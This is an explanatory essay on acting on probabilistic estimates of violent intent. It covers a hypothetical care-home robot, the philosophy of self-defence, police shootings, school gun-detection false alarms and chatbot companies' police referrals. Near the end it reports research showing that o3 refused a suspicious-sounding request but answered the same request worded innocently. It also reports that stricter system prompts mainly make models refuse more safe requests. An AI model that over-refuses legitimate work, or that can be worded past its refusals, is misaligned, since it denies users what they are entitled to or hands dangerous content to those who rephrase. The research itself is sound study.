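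Another argument for making the policy public is that people whom the robot may seize have a claim to know when it will do so. Without that knowledge, they can't avoid triggering it, object to the rule or complain that the robot broke it. The policy wouldn't stay secret anyway, since anyone who watches the robot long enough can learn roughly what triggers it.

The best compromise is to publish the loss table, the order of the robot's actions and the minimum certainty for force, but not every cue that its detectors use. An attacker who can't tell what p the robot has given him gains little from knowing that it restrains people at p = 0.78, but it would help him to know that it looks for a raised arm. Independent inspectors should still see everything, so that they can check whether the detectors use cues such as an unusual gait. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum post,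 quotes a similar idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity because they may be the only people who can convince an enemy that the country isn't preparing a surprise attack.

### When deterrence favours a tougher policy

The expected-loss calculation for a single encounter assumes the number of attacks is fixed. If a tougher response discourages later attacks, the calculation should include that benefit. At p = 0.05, calling out has an expected loss 1.8 lower than blocking. But if one block in 50 made somebody abandon a later attack with a loss of 100, each block would prevent an average loss of 2, making blocking the better choice.

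Some attackers count on nobody stepping in. Cooney and colleagues quote the man who murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 as saying, "I knew they wouldn't do anything, people never do". Later accounts have disputed the popular story that her neighbours simply watched, but his expectation is what matters for deterrence.

A tougher policy deters only if people fare better when they behave well. If the robot will seize a man whether or not he puts the footrest down, he has no reason to put it down. Deterrence depends on the difference between his chance of being stopped if he attacks and his chance if he doesn't. A detector with a d′ of 2 can catch 84% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 16%, a difference of 68 percentage points. Lowering its cut-off to catch 95% raises the false-alarm rate to 36% and reduces the difference to 59 points, so intervening more often can weaken deterrence.

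The man must also be someone a threat can influence. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's comparison of the two models, threats are safest against an aggressor who knows he is one, while concessions may be safer with one who doesn't. A resident who hits people because he thinks they are attacking him will probably take a tougher robot as proof that he is right. The rough carer is a better target for threats because she knows what she is doing, can see how the robot responds, and will have other chances to be rough. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and tried to satisfy him.

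Deterrence helps most clearly when an attacker makes threats. Suppose a man grabs a resident and says he will hurt her unless the robot backs away. The expected loss is 20 if the robot backs away and 30 if it steps in, so considering this incident alone, it should back away. But if half of all retreats lead someone to try the same threat again, always retreating has an expected total loss of 40 (20 + 10 + 5 and so on). Stepping in is then the better policy if a robot known to do so would face no more such threats. The woman he is holding now bears the extra expected loss of 10, while the benefit goes to future residents who may never know about it.

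## Can a probability justify using force on someone who may be innocent?

Asking one person to bear a risk for other people's benefit is harder to defend when the robot does the harm. Given the losses in the corridor case, the robot should seize a man once p rises above 0.78. If its estimates are well calibrated, one in five of the men it seizes at p = 0.8 meant no harm. Seizing them still has the lowest expected loss, but a man who was only returning a footrest, and whose hip broke when the robot seized him, could object that a lower total loss doesn't justify injuring him.

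The usual defence of acting on a probability goes like this:

1. It is permissible to harm a real attacker if that is the only way to protect the victim and the harm is in proportion to the threat.
2. Nobody can be certain that an attack is coming, so defenders can act only on evidence.
3. So it is permissible to use force on someone when the evidence that they are attacking is strong enough.

Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts the first premise, and the second is hard to deny. As Page points out, we could eliminate all mistakes in self-defence only by eliminating self-defence. But the conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. A defender is permitted to harm a real attacker because of what the attacker is doing, and evidence doesn't change what anyone is doing. Even at p = 0.8, a harmless man keeps his full right not to be wrestled to the floor, though the robot doesn't know he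 is harmless.

Philosophers therefore distinguish what is permissible given the defender's evidence (*evidence-relative*) from what is permissible given the facts (*fact-relative*). The argument shows at most that seizing the man can be permissible in the evidence-relative sense, so he may still have a complaint.

### The innocent twin

The philosopher Jeff McMahan invented the standard test case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) retells. A homeowner sees on the news that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's identical twin, who knows nothing about the escape, has a car breakdown near her house and rings the bell to ask to use her phone. She mistakes him for the murderer and aims her shotgun at him.

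Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to defensive harm, meaning that the harm doesn't wrong them.

| Account | What makes someone liable | Homeowner | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Being to blame for an unjust threat | Not liable | Not liable |
| Responsibility | Being morally responsible for an unjust threat, even without blame | Liable | Not liable |
| Causal | Being about to violate someone's right not to be harmed, whether or not by choice | Liable | Not liable |

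On the culpability account, the homeowner keeps her rights because she made an honest and understandable mistake. McMahan, who defends the responsibility account, thinks she gambled by aiming a gun at someone on uncertain evidence, so if she is wrong, it is fairer for her to suffer than for the twin. Critics reply that gambles are optional, but she was arguably required to shoot if she had good evidence that the man was about to murder her child. It seems unfair for her to lose her rights by doing what looked like her duty.

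Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account avoids this problem because it makes the homeowner liable for being about to kill the twin when she has no right to, whatever her reasons. But it also makes someone liable to be killed if the wind blows her down a well towards a person trapped at the bottom. Jonathan Quong's narrower explanation is that the homeowner is liable because she treats the twin as if he lacked a right that he has.

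These accounts disagree only about the homeowner. Nobody thinks the twin is liable, and the harmless man in the corridor is in the twin's position. A robot in the homeowner's place has no life to lose, so whether it would be liable to have its arm broken matters much less. The more important point is that the man it wrongly seizes has kept his rights on every one of these accounts.

Many philosophers think that a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and shouts "Time to die!" has little or no ground for complaint if the stranger hits him. A similar judgment applies to a person who fakes an attack to make the robot react, but not to a resident who raises a footrest because the robot frightened him.

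### Attackers who are not to blame

A real attacker with dementia may not be liable either, because a man who acts on a delusion is excused under both the responsibility and culpability accounts. So p can be much higher than the chance that force would not wrong him. If only three in ten attackers understand what they are doing, a man with p = 0.8 has a 0.24 chance of being liable.

Harming someone who isn't liable can still be permissible if it is the *lesser evil*. The familiar example is turning a runaway trolley away from five people towards one. But the good has to be much greater than the harm, because the person harmed still has a right not to be harmed.

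This can change what the robot should do even when it is certain of an attack. Restraining a real attacker has a loss of 10. Suppose his own injuries account for 6 of that. If they count three times as much because he isn't liable, the loss rises to 22. Blocking has a loss of 20, so if it doesn't hurt him, the robot should block him rather than restrain him. It should restrain him only if it can't get between the two residents, since the alternative would then be shouting, which has a loss of 60.

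The robot is also always a third party. Alexander (2013), in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, argues that a victim who kills an innocent attacker may have the same excuse as someone who acts under duress. A bystander has no such excuse because they aren't in danger, so their force against an innocent attacker is justified only if it is the lesser evil. Some philosophers also think people may give extra weight to those they have a special duty to protect. This gives a care robot little reason to favor one resident over the other, since it has a duty to both.

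Alexander sees the twin and the homeowner as two innocent people in conflict. A bystander who knew all the facts would have no more reason to help one than the other, unless some other consideration favored one of them. McMahan and Quong think the bystander should protect the twin. If two confused residents each think the other is attacking, the robot can avoid taking a side by standing between them.

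### How sure must a third party be?

Alexander describes all defence as *pre-emption*, because it comes before the act it is meant to prevent. The defender is therefore uncertain whether the attack will happen, how bad it would be, what else might stop it and whether the attacker is culpable. Alexander complains that almost no theorist has said how confident a defender must be that the attacker is culpable.

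In one of Alexander's examples, two people with drawn guns approach a victim. Either they hate the victim or somebody has tricked them into thinking the victim is a terrorist. A bystander can shoot both or do nothing. Alexander says the bystander's confidence that the two are culpable must be above 50%, because otherwise the bystander wouldn't believe it, but he can't say how far above.

An expected-loss calculation does give an answer, but it doesn't always put the threshold at 50%. Let q be the probability that the pair is culpable, and suppose for simplicity that the deaths of culpable attackers don't count. Shooting then kills 2 × (1 − q) innocent people on average, and doing nothing lets one die. So shooting is better when q is above 0.5, but that threshold is specific to this case. If killing an innocent person is twice as bad as letting one die, q has to be above 0.75. If the pair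 is about to kill ten people, shooting is better whatever q is.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Page discusses, also rejects fixed thresholds such as a 90% probability of liability. When many lives are at stake, a lower probability may be enough. The calculation doesn't remove the innocent pair's rights. If a bystander shoots them, their families have a claim to compensation that the culpable pair's families would not.

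### Police and uncertain threats

Page thinks that what the police may do about a suspicious movement depends partly on what the person has already done. In one case, a bank robber has shot a teller. When the police tell him to freeze, he moves his hands towards his waistband. Page would allow officers to shoot because the robber is more likely than most people to be reaching for a gun, and many lives may be at stake. The robber also created the danger, so it is fair for him to bear more of the risk of a mistake than the customers.

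In another case, police approach a man who is standing outside a shop after several car break-ins nearby. He can't hear them because he is listening to loud music through headphones hidden under his hat. He reaches into his pocket to turn the music down, and an officer shoots him. Page argues that a policy permitting this would need two things the United States lacks. The government would have to show that the policy is justified overall, using data on how often such movements turn out to be attacks. The police would also need a culture of valuing civilians' lives at least as highly as officers' lives.

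The limited data available are worrying. In an experiment that Page describes, actors in dim light turned and reached into their clothing, and 307 officers shot 38% of those who were unarmed. A report on Los Angeles County covers shootings in which officers thought someone was reaching for or holding a gun but nobody had confirmed a weapon. In 61% of them, the person was found immediately afterwards to be unarmed. This figure probably overstates the error rate, because officers who do find a gun tend to report that they saw it before firing, which puts the shooting in another category.

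A robot could supply better data, though slowly, since it can record every encounter, including those in which it did nothing.

The man with the footrest is more like the man with the headphones than like the bank robber. If he had already hit somebody, p would be higher, and the robot could reasonably take that into account. But if he has dementia, Page's argument from fairness wouldn't apply to him, because he didn't choose to put anyone in danger.

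### How much force is necessary?

Even a fully culpable attacker isn't liable to unlimited force. *Proportionality* rules out killing someone to avoid a slap. *Necessity* rules out doing more harm than the defence requires, but it is unclear what a defence requires when nothing is sure to work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a victim has a 0.9 chance of surviving if they kill the attacker and a 0.1 chance if they break the attacker's arm. Killing seems necessary there, but perhaps not if breaking the arm would give the victim a 0.7 chance.

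Alexander gives four options and asks which is necessary. In the figures below, the chances of saving the victim are Alexander's, rounded slightly, and the chances of killing the attacker are invented.

| Weapon | Chance of saving the victim | Chance of killing the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fists | 25% | 1% |
| Baseball bat | 60% | 20% |
| Gun | 90% | 70% |
| Grenade | 100% | 100% |

Lazar's answer is that each increase in the risk to the attacker needs a large enough reduction in the risk to the victim. To apply it, one has to decide how much the attacker's life counts. Suppose a culpable attacker's life counts a fifth as much as the victim's, while the life of someone mistaken for an attacker counts in full. The best weapon is then the one with the highest value of:

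p × chance of saving the victim − chance of killing × [0.2p + (1 − p)]

A defender who is certain of the attack should use the grenade. At a probability of 0.8 the gun is best, and at 0.6 the bat is. So doubt about whether someone is attacking limits how much force is necessary and also affects whether to use force at all. The corridor robot's series of thresholds works the same way.

Whether force is necessary also depends on what the defender could have brought. If a victim knows that someone will probably attack him today and leaves his Taser at home, it is doubtful that he can claim shooting the attacker was necessary. Jonas Haeg argues that such earlier choices make it harder to justify force against an innocent attacker, but not against a culpable one. Many attackers in a care home aren't culpable, so a manufacturer that left out a robot's loudspeaker to save money can't simply say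 that the robot had no gentler option.

### What the law asks

Criminal law focuses on what the defender believed. English courts judge a defender on the facts as she honestly believed them to be, even if that belief was unreasonable, but her force must be reasonable on those facts. American law generally requires the belief itself to be reasonable. Since *Graham v. Connor* in 1989, American courts have judged force used by police on whether it was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene.

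The threat usually also has to be *imminent*. According to Cooney and colleagues, Japan's criminal code permits appropriate force when criminal aggression is impending and there is no other way to avoid it. In a prominent American police handbook quoted by Page, "imminent" means "simply that the danger could happen at any moment". That definition is broad enough to cover almost anyone holding a footrest near a wheelchair.

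Alexander would drop imminence as a separate requirement when harm is probable enough. On this view, delay matters only because the attacker may change his mind or something may stop him. Delay also matters for a robot because it can use the time to call out and learn more.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned how far back a court should look when judging an officer's use of force. Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and fired two seconds later, killing him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. Felix was then clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life, so they ruled in his favour.

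The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule and held that courts must consider the "totality of the circumstances", because earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless. The Court didn't decide whether the shooting was reasonable, or whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him.

The ruling is about the police, but an engineer could easily build the moment-of-threat rule into a care-home robot's software. A robot that classifies only the last two seconds of video would detect a man holding up a piece of metal. If it kept the last five minutes, it might also detect that the metal was a footrest that had fallen off the wheelchair and that he had picked it up. The question the Court left open also matters for a robot that frightens a man into raising the footrest.

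### Reasonable belief without fear

People make allowances for the homeowner because she is frightened, has seconds to decide and may die if she hesitates. The robot also has only seconds, but it isn't frightened, and its designers, who were in no danger, spent months choosing how likely an attack must be before it uses force.

For a robot, "reasonable belief" must depend on how well people built and tested it. A court could ask whether the robot's probabilities were well calibrated and whether it used the evidence it had, including what happened before the last few seconds. An honest-belief test would be useless, because a badly designed robot acts on its estimate just as a well-designed one does.

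Someone also has to be held responsible for a robot's mistakes. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, a draft paper on police robots, Asaro (2016) argues that we can't hold a robot legally responsible and that holding its programmers responsible would be awkward or impossible, though people might be able to sue a police department over its robots.

Page reports that the philosopher Renée Jorgensen has proposed a stricter rule for human defenders. Because of racial bias, people may find it "reasonable" to feel threatened by a harmless Black man. Jorgensen argues that if society can't remove this bias, it should hold defenders accountable whenever they harm someone who posed no threat, however reasonable the mistake seemed. That rule is harsh on a terrified homeowner, but much less harsh on a company that can buy insurance. The company or the care home should compensate a harmless man whom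 its robot injures, even if p was accurate. It should also be held accountable for attacks that the robot should have stopped.

### One threshold, many people

The homeowner makes one decision and may hope that she is right, but a designer who sets a threshold for thousands of robots knows that some of their decisions will be wrong. Suppose a company's robots restrain 1,000 people a year, with p at 0.9 each time. If the robots are well calibrated, about 100 of those people will be harmless, and at least 70 almost certainly will be. The designer can foresee injuries to these harmless people without knowing who they are.

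That alone doesn't make the threshold wrong. People who build roads also know that some drivers will die on them. Quong argues that careful driving doesn't violate anyone's rights, even when a driver blamelessly loses control, because the practice benefits people overall. But he distinguishes the driver from the homeowner, who acts on the false assumption that the twin has lost his rights. A robot that grabs a harmless man because it takes him for an attacker is more like the homeowner.

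The designer's best reply is that the policy protects every resident, including those it sometimes harms. Restraint does lower the total loss compared with blocking. It reduces the loss by 10 for each of the 900 real attacks, or 9,000, and adds 35 for each of the 100 harmless people, or 3,500, for a net reduction of 5,500.

But the policy may not benefit everyone. Suppose the 5% of residents with Parkinson's disease suffer half of the wrongful restraints because the robot misreads how they walk. If they receive an equal share of the protection, they gain 450 and lose 1,750. Page quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that it should be possible to make a social order acceptable "to every last individual". The residents with Parkinson's could reasonably reject this policy, even though its total benefits exceed its total harms. Until the designer fixes the estimates, the robot should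 need more certainty before seizing anyone with Parkinson's.

### Should robots use violent force at all?

In his draft, Asaro worries that even the best prediction may not justify an irreversible act, and that judging a person by statistical tendencies treats him as an object rather than as someone who can explain himself. A driver caught speeding by a camera can later explain that he was taking a woman in labour to hospital, but someone who has been shot dead can't appeal. Asaro also argues that a robot clever enough to predict a blow should usually be able to intercept it without violence.

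Asaro's *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!* (2016) calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people. The Policing Project's *Force*, a set of proposed rules for police robots, would ban arming robots, using them in ways likely to injure someone, and using them to physically threaten a person.

Failing to use force can also leave innocent people to be harmed. Cooney and colleagues open with the murder of Kitty Genovese, whose attacker had half an hour because residents didn't hear her cries, ignored them or misunderstood them. If a robot is the only one there, a rule against force may leave the victim with no defender, and her death can't be undone either. Welinder, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, says police robots might reduce the need for deadly force, because a robot can confront an armed suspect without risking an officer's life.

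The strength of this reply depends on what the ban covers. If the robot may still block, a ban on restraint raises the loss from a real attack from 10 to 20. If the ban also covers blocking, because standing in a man's way counts as threatening him, the robot can only shout, and the loss is 60. Asaro doesn't seem to want to ban blocking, since he suggests that a robot could put itself between an attacker and the people he threatens. But even if blocking is allowed, a robot that may not restrain anyone can only shout when it can't get between them. So there is a good case for banning lethal force, a weaker one for banning restraint, and very little for banning blocking.

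### What the public accepts

Cooney and colleagues asked people in Japan and the United States what they thought of robots that defend others, and received 299 valid responses from Japan and 249 from the US. Each participant watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in which someone attacks a victim and a defender arrives to stop the attack. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable they found the defender's actions.

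On average, participants rated every defender neutral or better, except that Japanese participants rated the car below neutral. Participants in both countries found the car's defence and a robot's use of lethal force least acceptable. They found it most acceptable for a robot to respond to a lethal attack by pushing or disarming the attacker. Americans were more accepting of lethal force by a robot than Japanese participants were, but less accepting of those two milder responses. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans showed no significant preference.

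These results fit the idea that a robot should use the mildest force that works. But the attack in every video was unmistakable, so participants never judged a defender who had misread someone's intent. Someone who accepts a robot pushing a real attacker may not accept one that pushes five men, one of whom was only returning a footrest. To find out, researchers would have to show people an ambiguous scene, ask what the robot should do, and only then reveal what the man intended.

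## What has happened where machines already act on estimates of violent intent?

Software in American schools already looks for guns in camera footage, and chatbot companies look for violent plans in what users write. In the cases so far, the software raises the alarm and people decide how to respond. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on who checks it and whether the check can still stop the response.

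### A bag of crisps

Baltimore County, Maryland, has connected more than 7,000 school cameras to Gun Detect, a program made by Omnilert. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software estimates how likely an object is to be a gun. If the estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the image and may forward it to the school system, whose safety staff either cancel the alert or call the police.

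On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and one of them, aged 16, was holding a bag of crisps. The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it.
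- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: the first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

The students sued in November 2026. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that, according to their complaint, eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. The officers hadn't seen the cancellation. One officer thanked the students for not running, because "that would have been a real problem". A frightened student might well have run, and the officers could have taken that as a sign of guilt, just as the robot in the corridor misreads a man who raises the footrest because the robot is coming at him.

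According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the county over two years, fewer than 1% required telling the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects required telling the police. Some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so, as Matthews points out, the complaint goes too far in treating more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Even so, the figures show how a detector can flag mostly harmless objects when real threats are rare. Even an accurate 90% probability of a gun would not mean a 90% probability of an attack, since police officers in schools also carry guns.

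The failure at Kenwood came after human review had worked. Three people looked at the images and rejected the alert within two minutes, but the lawsuit alleges that the principal missed the cancellation and sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert. The inspector general found that someone who enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone could overlook a cancellation message, and that weak school procedures let cancelled alerts reach the police as if they were live.

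Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said its system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Any detector sensitive enough to catch most guns will sometimes flag something else, so this is a fair defence of the detector but a poor one of the whole system, which includes the messages that tell people an alarm is over.

The county has promised more training. The students want a court order, according to *Omnilert*, a page by their lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee. It would bar the county from using Gun Detect or anything similar until it has proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The order would do more than annual reminders, but the simplest fix may be for the software to put a large "cancelled" mark across the image whenever someone opens a cancelled alert. The principal's screenshot would then have included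 the mark.

All four students are Black. The Banner, a local news outlet, reports that the grandfather of the student with the crisps asked whether racial bias had played a part. The school system answered that "all alerts are based on objects, not individuals". But the inspector general found that the student's hand movements had helped trigger the alert, along with the bag's position and reflective surface, so the school system's answer doesn't rule out bias. Software that never identifies a face can still make more mistakes about some people than others. Checking whether this happened would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

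Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025) describes another false alarm in the same county a few weeks later.

### A gun that the software missed

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville and then killed himself. The school used Omnilert's gun-detection software. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shots. The complaint also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately explain how far detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible. No court has established that these allegations are true.

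If the cameras never had a clear view of the gun, a lower threshold would have done little except produce more false alarms elsewhere. Human reviewers couldn't have helped either, because they see only what the software flags. But because reviewers can reject false alarms, a school that has them can set the software's threshold lower than it otherwise could, as long as rejecting 24 of every 25 images doesn't make them less attentive.

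Review also takes time, about two minutes at Kenwood. Police there arrived six minutes after the principal's call, so in a real attack, waiting for the review would have lengthened the response from about six minutes to eight. A school could avoid this delay by calling the police immediately and cancelling later if the review found no threat. But it would then depend on the cancellation reaching the officers, which did not happen at Kenwood.

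Drones can also save time. In 2025 the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel was offering schools remotely piloted drones that could fire pepper rounds at a gunman or fly into him. The human pilot can look before firing and, like Arkin's patient robot, has no need to shoot first in self-defence. But a pilot who arrives after an alarm already expects a gunman, as the officers at Kenwood did. Mistakenly firing pepper rounds at someone is less dangerous than shooting him with a police pistol, though a drone that flies into a teenager at speed could still injure him badly.

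### When a chatbot company calls the police

A company that runs a chatbot has to judge intent from words alone. People write about killing when they are planning a murder, but also when they are writing a novel or are furious with a former boss.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says, "We assume the best of our users." It describes a presumption of harmlessness that evidence can overturn. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

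OpenAI's policy had been narrower. In an August 2025 blog post, the company said it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the attacker had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan it, and OpenAI's systems had flagged the chats for human review months earlier. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

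The April statement describes flexible criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a means and a time. OpenAI also says that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. So the company now accepts less complete evidence, but it has kept the word "imminent", which can exclude someone who is very likely to attack in several months' time.

Waiting to tell the police is reasonable if the company can keep watching and act later. However, OpenAI bans people who use its tools to plan violence and tries to stop them from opening new accounts. A ban stops the chatbot from helping them, but it also cuts off evidence that might have shown that an attack was close. The company should therefore have decided whether to tell the police by the time it bans someone.

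OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said referrals were helping disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. As Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, how many users or conversations they came from, or how the number compared with earlier quarters.

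In one case, OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil to the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. He was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then sent home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also said that the whole exchange should be examined. A violent sentence means something different if it answers a question in a role-playing game.

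His release doesn't show that the referral was a mistake, because he was released because of a delay in the investigation, according to Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*. Convictions are not clear evidence either. A Florida man told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and he received eight years' probation after OpenAI reported him, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His sentence shows that he broke the law, but it doesn't show that he would have killed her.

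Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, follows a similar procedure. In the case Wilkins describes, its software flagged the chats of a woman in Florida who had allegedly written about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. The woman now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary". Her explanation may be true, since people write in diaries about things they never mean to do, but someone planning an attack could also keep a diary.

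Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its April statement gives any figure for mistaken referrals. If the people it reported had, on average, a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, about 180 of the 200 would have been harmless. Reporting them all could still be the right policy for someone who thinks a missed attack is at least nine times as bad as a false report. But OpenAI doesn't control how much harm a false report does. One police force may just talk to the person, while another may jail them for weeks, so the same threshold can be too low in one country and too high in another.

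Mistakes would be hard to count because a police visit, like a robot blocking someone's way, may prevent the attack that would have shown the estimate was right. OpenAI could still publish how many flags its reviewers dismissed, how many referrals the police dropped, and how many attackers were users it had not reported. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including any of these figures.

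### Depending less on intent

The October announcement also set limits that apply whatever the user intends. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests they are violent.

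In effect, OpenAI assumes the worst about anyone who asks such questions. That policy did very badly in the corridor when attacks were rare, but here a false alarm only gives a historian a vaguer answer. Suppose one in a million people who ask is planning an attack, and vaguer answers stop a tenth of those attacks. Limiting the answers is then worthwhile if a mass attack is more than ten million times as bad as one unsatisfying answer, and many people would agree that it is. If attackers can easily find the details elsewhere, the limit stops fewer attacks and is much less worthwhile.

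OpenAI had already moved away from training its models to judge intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the older method, which taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, so anyone who could guess which wording sounded innocent could get the information.

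*Safe-completion* training judges the answer instead. During training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Full instructions for something dangerous might be very helpful (h = 1) but completely unsafe (s = 0), so they get no reward. A bare refusal is safe but hardly helpful, and might get 0.1. General safety advice with a referral to a licensed professional might get 0.6, so the model learns to give that. Neither score requires the model to know who is asking. Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should, under the policy, refuse to give even general information that it would give to anybody else.

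A loss table with invented numbers shows why this makes the intent estimate less important. Here p is the probability that the user intends harm.

| Response | Loss if the user intends harm | Loss if the user is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 100 | 0 |
| General guidance | 5 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 8 |

If the model can only comply or refuse, it should refuse when p is above 0.07, so its estimate must be accurate enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.10. If it can also give general guidance, doing so is best for any p between about 0.02 and 0.55, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten within that range without changing the best response. In the corridor, blocking the man's path is likewise the best response over a wide range of estimates.

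To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and graded their answers to about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model trained on safe completions gave safer answers than the other model when the user's purpose was unclear, and about equally safe answers when the purpose was clearly malicious or harmless. In a separate comparison, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's more helpful in 30%.

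Its mistakes also tended to be less serious. The same was true of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

Safe completions work because the chatbot controls something the attacker wants. The robot in the corridor could use the same method only if the man asked it to hand him the footrest. The method also does not help a company decide whether to call the police, because a police report, however it is worded, could harm a user who intended no violence.

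### Telling a model to be careful

An easier way to make a chatbot cautious is to instruct it to be cautious. Companies do this with a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used signal detection theory to test whether such instructions help models tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only make them refuse more of both.

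They tested 13 models on the same requests with eight kinds of instruction, such as to answer directly, to refuse dangerous requests or to ask for clarification. Each kind had three versions. The vague version told the model to prioritise safety, the explicit one added conditions for refusing, and the most detailed one also told the model what to do when unsure, such as refusing by default. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a correct detection, and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

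Besides discriminability, d′, they calculated the *response criterion*:

c = −½ × [z(share of unsafe requests refused) + z(share of safe requests refused)]

A model with a lower c refuses more readily, whether or not the request is unsafe. The last two columns below follow from the average d′ and c under the usual bell-curve assumptions.

| Instructions | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
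|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubt | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

More detailed instructions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, while the small differences in d′ could be chance. All 13 models also refused more readily when told to refuse dangerous requests than when told to answer directly, but the effect on d′ was much smaller and varied from model to model. The choice of model affected d′ most.

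An instruction like "if in doubt, refuse" changes the threshold for refusing without changing the evidence. This can still be useful if the threshold was wrong. Instructions could also introduce a milder response, such as asking a question, which is a chatbot's equivalent of calling out to the man in the corridor. When Gupta and Tanwisuth told models to ask about unclear requests, the share of responses that asked for clarification rose from 32% to 47%.

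The results are less reliable for the most capable models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered only 28 to 30 requests under each set of instructions, compared with 850 for each of the ten open-weight models. A small language model sorted the responses, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with it on only 69%. The study also counts any response to an unsafe request other than a refusal as a failure to detect the danger. A model that recognised the danger and gave a harmless general answer would therefore get a lower d′, even though safe-completion training teaches models to respond this way.

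### Who checks before someone gets hurt

The responses in these cases differ widely in how much harm a false alarm does, and mostly the harmful ones have a human check.

| Response | What a false alarm does | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail in an answer | Makes the answer less useful | Nobody |
| Ending a chat automatically | Cuts off someone who may need help | Nobody |
| Referral to the police | Can lead to a police visit, arrest or weeks in jail | Company reviewers, then the police |
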